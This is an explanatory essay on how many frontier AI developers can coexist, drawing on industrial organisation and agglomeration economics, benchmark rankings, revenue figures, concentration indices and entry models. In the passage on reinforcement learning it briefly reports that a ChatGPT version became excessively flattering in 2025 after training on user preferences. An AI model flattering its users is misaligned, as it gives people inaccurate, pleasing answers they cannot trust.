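# Agglomeration economics and how many frontier AI developers can coexist

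## What a frontier developer is and how many there are

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability available. In December 2026 the best-known examples are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Each spends billions of dollars on computing power (usually called compute), skilled people and data before a new model earns anything.

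Industries with heavy up-front costs often end up with few firms. Two branches of economics may together help to settle whether the frontier has room for one or two AI developers, a small lasting group, or many. Industrial organisation deals with how costs and competition determine the number of firms in a market. Agglomeration economics deals with why firms in the same trade cluster in the same places, as AI developers do around San Francisco, and what they gain from it. The number of developers affects prices, and it also affects safety, because it influences how hard developers race and how easily they could agree to slow down.

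### How developers make and sell a model

A frontier developer first experiments by training many small models to learn which designs and data mixtures justify a bigger budget. It then pre-trains a model in one very large run on many thousands of chips, during which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and code. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller and more specific data, including people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and handles particular kinds of work. Finally, the developer runs the finished model for users, which is called inference.

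Developers make money from inference in several ways. They sell subscriptions to a chat app, and they charge other companies by the token for calling the model from their own software through an API. Google also builds its models into products it already sells, such as its office software. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model). The mix of revenue varies a lot between developers. 吕 (2026), in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, reported that OpenAI drew more than 65% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, while Anthropic drew 75–85% from businesses using its API.

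*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) sorts the costs by how they change as use grows. Pre-training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model answers one question or a hundred billion. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each area of use. Inference has a marginal cost because each extra answer takes chip time and electricity. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and notes that such estimates usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs before it.

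Economies of scale mean that a firm's average cost falls as it produces more. A model that costs $130 million to train adds ten cents to the cost of each answer if it gives 1.3 billion answers, and a tenth of a cent if it gives 130 billion. A rival with an equally expensive model and a hundredth of the customers therefore has a hundred times the fixed cost per answer. Korinek and Vipra add economies of scope, since the same model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check code, which lets a developer recover one training bill from many markets.

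All of this is also true of ordinary software, except that inference has a significant cost. According to 吕's figures, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose within a year from 38% to between 70% and 85%. Even at the higher margin, running the model cost 15 to 30 cents per dollar of inference revenue.

A natural monopoly is a market in which average cost keeps falling until a single firm serves everybody. A second water company, for example, would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets, and customers would end up paying for both. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. A messaging app, for example, is useless until a second person joins. Agglomeration economies are productivity gains from being near other firms, workers or facilities. A film studio in Los Angeles can hire a specialist camera crew for a week because other studios nearby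 employ that crew for the rest of the year.

### Internal and external economies

Concentration in a few firms and concentration in a few places have different causes and different effects on the number of firms, although they are easy to confuse.

Internal economies are cost savings that a firm gains from its own growth. Spreading the cost of training a model over more answers is one example. When Anthropic serves another billion answers, its average cost falls, but other firms' costs don't. The largest firm can then undercut or outspend the others, which helps it grow further, and the market tends towards one firm or a few.

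External economies benefit every firm in a place or an industry. A pool of experienced engineers in San Francisco makes hiring easier for the smallest start-up there as well as for OpenAI, and a new firm that moves in deepens the pool for the rest. These economies can support many competitors without any of them being large, and each is better off than it would be elsewhere. So knowing that frontier AI gathers in one city is little help in judging whether two firms or twenty can survive there, unless we also know which firms benefit.

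Contracts also shift the boundary between internal and external savings. Suppose a giant data centre costs less per chip than a small one. The saving is internal if only the owner uses the centre. If the owner rents space to rivals, they get some of the saving, and how much depends on the rent. Frontier developers already supply compute to rivals. According to 吕, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, and reportedly committed $200 billion over five years to Google for cloud services and chips.

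### Who stands at the frontier

"At or near the highest capability" leaves open how near. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points. GPT-6 Astra had 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, 46. There were two frontier developers if the cut-off was five points below the leader, three if it was ten, and at least four if it was twelve.

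One day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and the five-point count rose from two to three. By late November the order had changed again, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 (AiSeek, *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level*, 2026).

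The choice of tests matters about as much as the date. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that Argon and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53, and declared Google back among the top three after more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, and the same two models scored seven points apart.

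The developers' rankings vary even more on individual tests. Artificial Analysis had just ranked Carbon first overall, but on the index's test of long office tasks it trailed Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored highest of the four. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but calls it bad at software engineering.

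Ordinary users produce yet another order. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings of the kind chess players have. For the week of 9–15 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists two Google models at the top (1526 and 1522), then Meta's Muse Wonder (1511) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1507). Anthropic held five of the first eight places, Google two and Meta one, which left none for OpenAI. (A model enters the list only after it has collected enough votes, so OpenAI's November release may simply have been missing.)

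The best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu sat about 40 points below the leader. In the formula Korinek and Vipra give for such ratings, the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). A 40-point gap therefore gives the leader about a 56% chance of winning, which is a small advantage. People comparing answers to everyday questions may no longer be able to tell the leaders from the followers, but the leaders still do better on hard professional tasks.

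On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong on almost any list of frontier developers in December 2026. Meta, SpaceX's xAI unit and Moonshot belong on a slightly looser one. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, all Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. The count is three on a strict definition, six on a looser one and about ten if "near" includes the close followers.

### Revenue, usage and compute

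In late 2026 several commentators counted frontier developers by money rather than capability and arrived at two. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI, "headed to about $70 billion".

The first of those numbers is reliable because it comes from Anthropic's own filing with the US securities regulator, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The second is probably wrong. OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks. Mills (2026) reported almost $70 billion in *Scoop* on 29 September, citing unnamed sources. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two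 months earlier. The two leaks therefore differ by some $20 billion for the same week in September.

Companies may define annualised run rate differently. It is an informal measure that scales a company's revenue from a recent period up to a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage.

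Quarterly revenue offers a rough check. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, both growing at roughly 50% a quarter. If OpenAI's sales grew steadily at that rate, it took in about $3.8 billion in September, or about $46 billion annualized. The same calculation gives about $77 billion for Anthropic, close to what it reported a month later. So $81 billion against $50 billion looks like the better comparison, and the revenue gap is much wider than Parekh suggests.

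Pejic also sees two leading contenders, but names Anthropic and Google. Revenue tables tend to leave Google out because much of its AI income comes from subscriptions to its office software and cloud services. The two writers, eight days apart, agreed that there were two contenders but disagreed about the second, which is some reason not to rely on the number two.

Shares of usage depend heavily on whose usage is counted. Pejic puts Anthropic at 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, nearly double OpenAI's share, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they pick. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter had a 19% share, no other reached 16%, and Chinese open-weight models took about 66% of the traffic. These data exclude people who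 use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and Akimitsu warns that a single platform does not capture all usage. The shares also change quickly. Forlini reports that Google's Neon was gaining share on OpenRouter within weeks of its release, and that Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was well received in early December.

Public figures on compute mostly describe contracts for future capacity rather than chips in use. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and about half of it due by the end of 2030. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Google designs its own chips and owns its own cloud, so comparing contracts misses much of its compute.

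### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, turns a list of market shares into one number. Square each share in percent and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US competition agencies have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, when they lowered the threshold from 2,500.

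Akimitsu supplies the numbers for a worked case. In 2025 organisations around the world released 164 models that count as "frontier" in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese organisations released 79 of them (48.17%) and American ones 68 (41.46%). The index by nationality is then

48.17² + 41.46² ≈ 2,320 + 1,719 = 4,039,

and the other 17 models could add at most 107 points, if they all came from one country. The result corresponds to about two and a half equal countries.

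Grouping the models of 2025 by developer instead of by country gives an index of around 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. This is the lowest concentration figure in circulation, in good part because the method counts every model once, however many people use it. A developer that releases ten modest models therefore weighs more than one that releases two excellent ones. A list of 164 models from a single year must also include some well below the frontier as defined here. The figure reflects how many organisations can build a notable model and is weak evidence of how many can build the best.

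Akimitsu also reports that the index by nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Akimitsu marks the 2026 value as provisional, and it rests on only 23 models up to July. A fair comparison therefore uses 2025, when the index was roughly 490 by developer and 4,040 by country. The country figure is still about eight times as high because nearly all of the many developers are in two countries.

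Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the market's HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's squared share fell from 4,225 to 1,156, which is more than the index's total fall, because growth in other developers' shares partly offset it. The market shares are the weak point, since Du's three datasets cover prices, training costs and technical details of models, but not sales or usage. Du also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" using the old threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated under the current one.

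The direction of the fall is still believable. Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate for the end of 2023 in which OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, and they counted 16 labs whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. However, Microsoft was reselling OpenAI's models. Those three shares give an HHI of 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft are treated as separate firms and 4,810 if they are treated as one supplier. Because the choice of who counts as a developer can nearly double the index, a concentration figure for AI is hard to interpret without its method.

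| Yardstick | Date | Result | Developers it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, test index | 28 Oct 2026 | Google 59, Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57 (Artificial Analysis, Artificial Analysis) | 3 |
| Best model, user votes | 9–15 Nov 2026 | Google 1526, Meta 1511, Anthropic 1507 (IT之家) | 3, with others close |
| Annualised revenue | 31 Oct and 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic $81bn, OpenAI about $50bn (EconoTimes, Forlini) | 2, Google not reported |
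| Usage on OpenRouter | 20 July 2026 | HHI 1,149 (Akimitsu) | about 9 |
| Compute under contract | Nov 2026 | Anthropic $901bn, OpenAI about $750bn (EconoTimes, Parekh) | 2, Google not comparable |
| Models released | 2025 | HHI about 490 (Akimitsu) | about 20 |

Every row is based on what outsiders can see, and developers keep some of their best work internal. "Available" is also used a little loosely, because Carbon took first place in October while Google was still limiting it to selected users.

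In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's internal scores for how poorly its base models predict the next token, where lower is better. Parekh estimates from the chart that GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. The gap between the unreleased model and the best public one is therefore larger than the gap between the last two public models. Each developer computes this score on its own data, so it can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic or Google. Their unreleased models could rank differently from their public ones, and outsiders have little means of checking.

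## Three views of how many can last

Counts of frontier developers in late 2026 range from two to about twenty, depending on the criteria used. Economists, lawyers and the head of one developer have given three kinds of answer to how many can last: one or two, a small lasting group, or many. Nearly all accept that the best models cost a great deal to build, but they disagree about whether a rival can come close to matching those models for much less money, whether users' data help the leader, and whether newcomers can obtain everything else they need.

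### One or two

The argument for one or two developers is that AI is a natural monopoly, a condition that economists write as

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂.

C is the cost of producing a given number of answers, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of answers supplied by two firms that split the customers. Economists call costs that satisfy the inequality subadditive. Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One developer spends F + cQ to supply all Q answers, while two spend 2F + cQ in total. If the two models are alike, customers gain nothing from the second training run.

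Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this idea to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). He concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing cost a lot and network effects are strong. Goldstein and Salib (2026), who reject his conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, quote the central step in his argument, that the average computing cost of each query "seems likely to decrease continually". Narechania was less worried about ordinary software because writing a program, though far more expensive than copying it, costs very little compared with building a power plant and a grid. Society therefore loses little when several firms write competing programs. By that reasoning, the case for monopoly gets stronger as training gets more expensive.

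User data add to the advantage. The first product in a market collects recent, relevant data from that market's customers before any competitor can. The data improve the product, which attracts more users and widens the lead. The largest firm then has both the lowest average cost and the best model.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traced the supply chain from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. A new developer needs chips, which a few firms dominate, and cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the market. It must also pay for the training run. Data used to be the cheap input, but websites that once gave their text away have started to block AI developers or charge them, and Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit partly to get health data. They conclude that the number of foundation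 models (large general models that other firms adapt) for any kind of application "may be quite limited". They add in a parenthesis that perhaps it should be, because duplicate training wastes money. For this reason, Narechania recommends public oversight like that once applied to railways and telephone companies, rather than relying on more competition.

Neither work commits to exactly one firm. Narechania and Sitaraman usually write of an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, and *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, an undated summary of an interview with Narechania, uses the phrase "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly". Their main claim is that costs and data keep pushing the number of firms down.

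In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek reached a similar conclusion but put much less weight on data. They rated network effects as minor and relied on fixed costs, economies of scope and scarce inputs. The early leaders already had the chips and the experienced researchers, so a newcomer would have to pay a premium to hire people away from them. They cited a projection that the computing for a single model would cost more than US GDP by 2036 if models kept growing at the same rate. The trend has to break before then, but until it does, fewer firms would be able to afford each new model.

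Vipra and Korinek applied all this only to the frontier. They expected intense competition behind it, where developers can manage with older chips, smaller models and engineers who are easier to find. A few leaders would set the price of the best models, and everyone else would compete for the remaining demand. They also noted that Microsoft and Google had both priced their AI assistants for office software at $30 per user per month, and wondered whether a duopoly was emerging.

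### Why Korinek and Vipra changed their picture

When Vipra and Korinek published in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By their next draft, in November 2024, 16 labs had overtaken it. On the ranking by user votes, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic were within 54 points of one another, and the original GPT-4 was 100 points below the lowest of them. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Meta was giving away a model that ranked in the top ten.

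OpenAI had also cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading labs barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the marginal cost. Customers benefit, but developers have nothing left over to pay for training.

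Their account of costs hardly changed between the drafts, and they still expected the cost of a frontier model to rise quickly. The new evidence showed that competitors could catch up with a technical lead as large as GPT-4's in little more than a year.

They kept monopoly as a risk because firms can't sell at marginal cost forever. They compared what might follow to digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many firms entered, competed hard and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors raised their profits. Economists call this kind of outcome tipping. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to own the survivor. Fierce competition in 2024 is therefore weak evidence against a monopoly later, since a contest to become the monopolist would look much the same.

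Four forces helped platform markets tip toward a few dominant firms: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops, and users' reluctance to switch. Korinek and Vipra find network effects much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They acknowledge feedback from data but don't consider it the main source of better models. Costs are the more serious problem because they are rising much faster than platforms' costs did, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They suspect that rising costs contributed to several disguised takeovers in 2024, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI.

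They added an "intelligence feedback loop", in which AI models help write code and do research, so the lab with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, its lead grows. A model that could improve itself without people would make the effect much stronger and could leave one lab with a large monopoly. Unlike a loop that runs on user data, this one needs no customers, so a developer could pull ahead using a model it never sells.

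### A small lasting group

People who expect only a few frontier developers to last usually agree that knowledge leaks. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj borrow two questions from the economist David Teece's work on who profits from an invention. Can the inventor stop others from copying it? If not, do the copiers need anything else to compete, and who owns it? The second answer often explains why an inventor loses out to a larger company that owns factories or a sales network.

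For AI they answer that patents and secrecy won't keep rivals out for long. However, a developer also needs what Teece called complementary assets, and Azoulay and colleagues describe six:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the ability to serve a model to many users
- procedures for safety and governance
- benchmarks and other measures of quality
- large amounts of data that aren't public
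- feedback from users that improves the model

A lead in one of these can help with the others. A developer with many users, for example, gets more feedback and can spread the cost of its infrastructure across them. Large technology companies control many of these assets and can ration access to them, so Azoulay and colleagues expect an oligopoly. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of the leaders' models, as app makers do on smartphones.

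They support this with examples from older industries. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's online store quite well, but that didn't help them much. In aerospace, personal computers and disk drives, a few firms often dominated even while performance improved enormously and the technology spread. They are replying to a leaked 2023 Google memo, which predicted that open-source developers would overtake both Google and OpenAI because neither had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors.

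They allow for one exception, a "rogue" giant. A large company might give its models away to improve its other products, attract researchers or weaken its rivals, and smaller firms could then build on those models. Meta was the candidate when they wrote, though they doubted it would keep giving its models away.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four, players", and expected the same number in AI. He argued that network effects produce monopolies like Facebook, while very high entry costs produce markets with a few firms. Someone entering the cloud business with $100 billion would also be betting that they could match the existing firms' expertise. If they succeeded, the added competition would lower the profits that had attracted them.

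Amodei also explained how the group could make money. He had in mind a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price stays above cost, rather than Bertrand price competition, which would eliminate their profits. He thinks differences between models also help, because Claude, GPT and Gemini differ from each other more than cloud services do. He gave a stylised example of why developers still lose money. A model costs $1 billion to train, and a year later it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In that same year the company spends $10 billion training its successor, so it loses $7 billion. Amodei expects profits once training budgets stop multiplying, which must happen eventually because the economy can't triple every year as compute does.

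Patel objected that a developer earns its margin by having a better model than the alternatives, so one that stopped training might have two months of profit left. Amodei replied that developers would keep training, but at a roughly constant cost per generation. The small-group view depends on the cost of training, which must stay high enough to keep newcomers out but fall enough relative to revenue for three or four firms to pay for it.

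Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that his company belongs to a stable group and isn't a monopolist, but others make the same comparison. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) likens the industry to cloud computing, with room for several companies as long as each can sustain massive investment. Narechania and Sitaraman would accept the comparison but draw a less comfortable lesson. They describe the cloud as an oligopoly that customers find so hard to leave that some businesses wouldn't switch providers for a 20% discount.

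Amodei offered one argument against his own view, which is that if AI models learn to build AI models, the ability to make them could spread through the whole economy and leave no developer with any protection. Patel thought this likely, because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence and its methods already spread unusually fast. Korinek and Vipra also start from AI that does AI research, but they conclude that it leads to a monopoly. The outcome depends on who has the best research model and for how long. A lab that keeps the model internal pulls ahead, but the others catch up if everyone can rent or download something nearly as good.

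### Many

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, make the fullest case that many developers can compete. They believe earlier writers missed the emergence of cheap open-weight followers and the shift to training by trial and error. The earlier work they list includes the RAND Corporation's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), and *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* by Schrepel and Pentland (2025). They write that everything on their list predates both changes. This holds for the papers from 2022 and 2023, but it can't be quite right for the whole list, which includes a manuscript from October 2025.

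Goldstein and Salib begin by comparing the cost of training, which they accept is large, with the size of the market. On their rough figures, GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, running ChatGPT costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Under the formula above, one developer could serve those users for $6 billion and two could do it for $7 billion. The inequality still holds, because one firm would be cheaper, but the revenue would easily cover the costs of two.

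This works only if prices stay high enough to cover fixed costs. Goldstein and Salib themselves give the example of two ping-pong ball factories, either of which could supply the whole world. The factories compete until both sell at marginal cost, and neither recovers what it cost to build. AI developers can avoid this outcome only if their products differ or if entry costs the second developer much less than the first, and Goldstein and Salib argue that both are true.

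They give two reasons why the second entrant pays less. One is that better methods make training cheaper. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost a follower about $590 million in six months, $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. Better methods alone therefore don't support their statement that an equally good model is "cheap" six months later.

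The other reason is that capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error then takes about a million times as much compute, while a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has only about 12% more error. Both effects together mean that a follower who waits a year could get within 12% of the $1 billion model for about $35 million. The argument depends on how much customers care about the 12%. If the hardest tasks are worth the most money, a small difference in error could still mean a large difference in revenue.

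Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a competitor could soon have built a second railway for much less than the first, and a railway monopoly wouldn't have lasted. Their main example of a fast follower is DeepSeek, whose V3 model they describe as better than GPT-4 at a small fraction of the training cost. They expect such followers to persist, so any new capability would earn high profits only briefly.

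On data, they argue that training methods have changed. Developers used to improve models mainly by having them predict more text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends on how many good practice environments a developer's engineers can build, and users' conversations matter little. Too much training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025. They grant that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades by guiding people through the work. Korinek and Vipra had also given user data a small role, so the dispute on this point is mostly with Narechania and, to a lesser extent, Azoulay and colleagues.

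Finally, customers want different things. Some people prefer Claude's manner, others find that ChatGPT is better at mathematics, and many may keep paying for both. Narechania had already allowed for this with the example of two song-recommendation services, one that matches genres and one that matches lyrics. When products differ enough, no single firm can satisfy everyone, however low its costs.

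Goldstein and Salib claim that many developers will compete in the market for advanced models as a whole, and that followers will keep the leaders from charging much. But they agree that only a few firms operate at the very front, and they are close to Amodei on that number. Their sketch of a possible 2045 has four leading AI companies, each with revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of about 1%. They even think today's concentration may be near the ideal, because temporary profits reward innovation and followers soon compete them away.

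Goldstein and Salib also consider only the market for models, leaving out chips, cloud computing and the effects of one company owning several layers. Azoulay and colleagues base much of their case on those layers. Goldstein and Salib could be right that training a good model is getting cheap, and the owners of data centres could still decide who can serve it to a hundred million people.

### Commoditisation and capital

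Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks separately how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Commoditisation means that buyers stop caring whose model they use. Two possible answers to each question give four scenarios.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
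| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: many firms catch up, and models sell like medicines whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can produce them |
| **Models distinct** | Specialised Frontiers: different firms lead in different fields, helped by their own data | Big AI: each generation takes more compute, data and money, and only giants keep up |

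In Brent Crude AI, commoditisation does not allow many developers to survive, though commentators often take it as a sign that many will. Buyers see no difference between models, so developers compete on price, and the high cost of training leaves room for only a few of them. If the price falls all the way to marginal cost, even those few may not all survive. This scenario fits Korinek and Vipra's description of 2024 well, with its close substitutes, thin margins and rising costs, and it explains how they could see fierce competition and still worry about a shake-out.

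Amodei and Funcas both compare AI with cloud computing and expect a handful of developers, but the profits would be very different in the two cases. Amodei expects models to stay distinct, which fits Big AI. Funcas sees the differences in performance shrinking while scale, distribution and finance matter more, which is closer to Brent Crude AI. According to Gahntz, the assumptions behind the developers' high valuations hold only in Big AI.

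Goldstein and Salib draw on both scenarios in which little capital is needed. The low-cost followers they describe belong in Generic AI, and the users with a favourite model fit better in Specialised Frontiers. In Specialised Frontiers, the total number of developers can also be a poor measure of competition, because twenty developers could each lead in one field while any single kind of work had only one or two serious suppliers.

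Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four of Gahntz's scenarios. Even a market with many developers could therefore depend on a few companies further up the supply chain.

### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about costs, data and catching up, so evidence can count for or against them. They are harder to test on location, because few of these writers say much about it. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers at frontier labs gain from working with each other, but don't say whether those gains stay within one lab or also reach its neighbours. Amodei worries that economic growth could reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while hardly rising elsewhere, but that concerns who benefits from AI more than who can build it. The table's entries on location are therefore inferences from each view's other arguments.

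| | One or two | A small lasting group | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | The cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market, so fewer firms can pay | Entry takes huge capital and rare expertise, but revenue covers the costs of a few firms | Matching any given capability soon becomes cheap enough for newcomers |
| **Data** | Users' data improve the leader's model and widen its lead | Private data and user feedback are among several assets that large firms control | Practice environments built by engineers matter more than users' data |
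| **Location** | The leader gathers the best people, and the gains stay inside the firm | A few neighbouring developers share skilled people and suppliers, and outsiders struggle | Methods travel quickly, so followers can succeed far from the leaders |
| **Catching up** | The gap widens, especially once models do much of the research | Members of the group overtake one another, but newcomers rarely join | Followers stay about six months behind and keep the leaders' prices down |

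## How fixed costs limit the number of firms

In all three views, a frontier model has a high fixed cost, but the views differ on how many developers can coexist as a result. Economists have two standard models for predicting the number of firms from costs. In the simpler one, the fixed cost is given, and a growing market adds firms. In the other, firms choose how much to spend on being better than their rivals, and a growing market may add no firms.

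### Duplication and survival

The natural-monopoly argument rests on subadditivity, which holds whenever there is a fixed cost F on top of a constant cost c per answer. Novels and video games have a similar cost structure, yet many producers supply each market. Subadditivity implies that a second firm wastes F by repeating the first one's work, but the second firm can still survive if customers pay enough to cover F twice.

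Radio illustrates the difference because a station's costs hardly change when another listener tunes in. Berry and Waldfogel counted 2,509 stations in American cities and estimated that 649 would have been best for stations and advertisers taken together, according to a summary in *Entry*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Ellison, 2022). By this estimate, which leaves out what listeners gain from variety, about three-quarters of the stations were wasteful, and they stayed in business by taking listeners from each other.

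Capacity limits can also eliminate subadditivity itself. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, gives the example of a plant whose average cost is lowest at 10,000 units in a market that buys 30,000, so three firms can supply the market at the lowest possible cost. An AI developer's average cost keeps falling only while it can get more chips and electricity at the same price. If these run short, c rises with Q, and a rival with its own data centres may serve the extra customers more cheaply even after paying for a training run.

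On the other hand, F + cQ may understate the advantage of a single developer, because a developer with more chips can also train a better model. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many". It writes output as proportional to

I × Tᵏ,

where I is the compute that runs the model, T is the compute that trained it, and k is around 1. Doubling I runs twice as many copies. Doubling T makes each copy about twice as productive. A developer that doubles both gets four times the output from twice the compute. It follows that splitting a fixed stock of chips equally between two developers would halve their combined output, and splitting it among four would cut it to a quarter.

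Epoch cautions that the value of k is very uncertain, that developers can trade training against inference only over a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some point more training stops helping with a given task. The argument also holds prices constant, although four times the output would probably sell for less per unit. It is a strong argument that duplication wastes compute, but it doesn't show that customers would refuse to pay for the duplication.

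### When the fixed cost is given

Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI whatever the price, and N identical developers each decide how much to supply. This is Cournot competition, which Amodei expects in AI. If total output is X, the price is p = S/X. A developer that sells one more unit gains p, but it also pushes down the price of everything else it sells, which costs it p times its market share. With equal shares of 1/N, each developer stops expanding when

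p(1 − 1/N) = c.

The margin is therefore 1/N of the price. Each developer has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it, so before paying F it earns

S/N × 1/N = S/N².

New developers enter as long as this covers F, which gives

N = √(S/F).

The number of firms grows with the square root of market size relative to fixed cost because each entrant both takes a share of the revenue and lowers everyone's margin. A market must therefore be four times as large relative to the fixed cost to support twice as many firms.

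As an illustration, with round numbers that aren't estimates of any developer's accounts, let customers spend $150 billion a year.

| Fixed cost per developer, per year | √(S/F) | Developers, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.2 | 12 |
| $10 billion | 3.9 | 4 |
| $40 billion | 1.9 | 2 |

Strictly, four developers would earn $9.4 billion each, a little less than the $10 billion they need, so rounding down gives 12, 3 and 1. A cost of $10 billion sounds like an obvious barrier, but it leaves room for three or four firms in a market of this size and would leave room for about twelve in a market ten times larger. If the fixed cost and the market both grow tenfold, the number stays where it was. (Which of the two is growing faster in AI is a question for the developers' accounts.)

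The number also depends on how hard firms compete. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019), a handbook chapter on these models, derives a general rule in which the number of firms rises with S and falls with F and the intensity of price competition. Price competition as extreme as that between Goldstein and Salib's ping-pong ball factories leaves room for only one firm, however large the market grows. Differentiated products or a cartel leave room for more.

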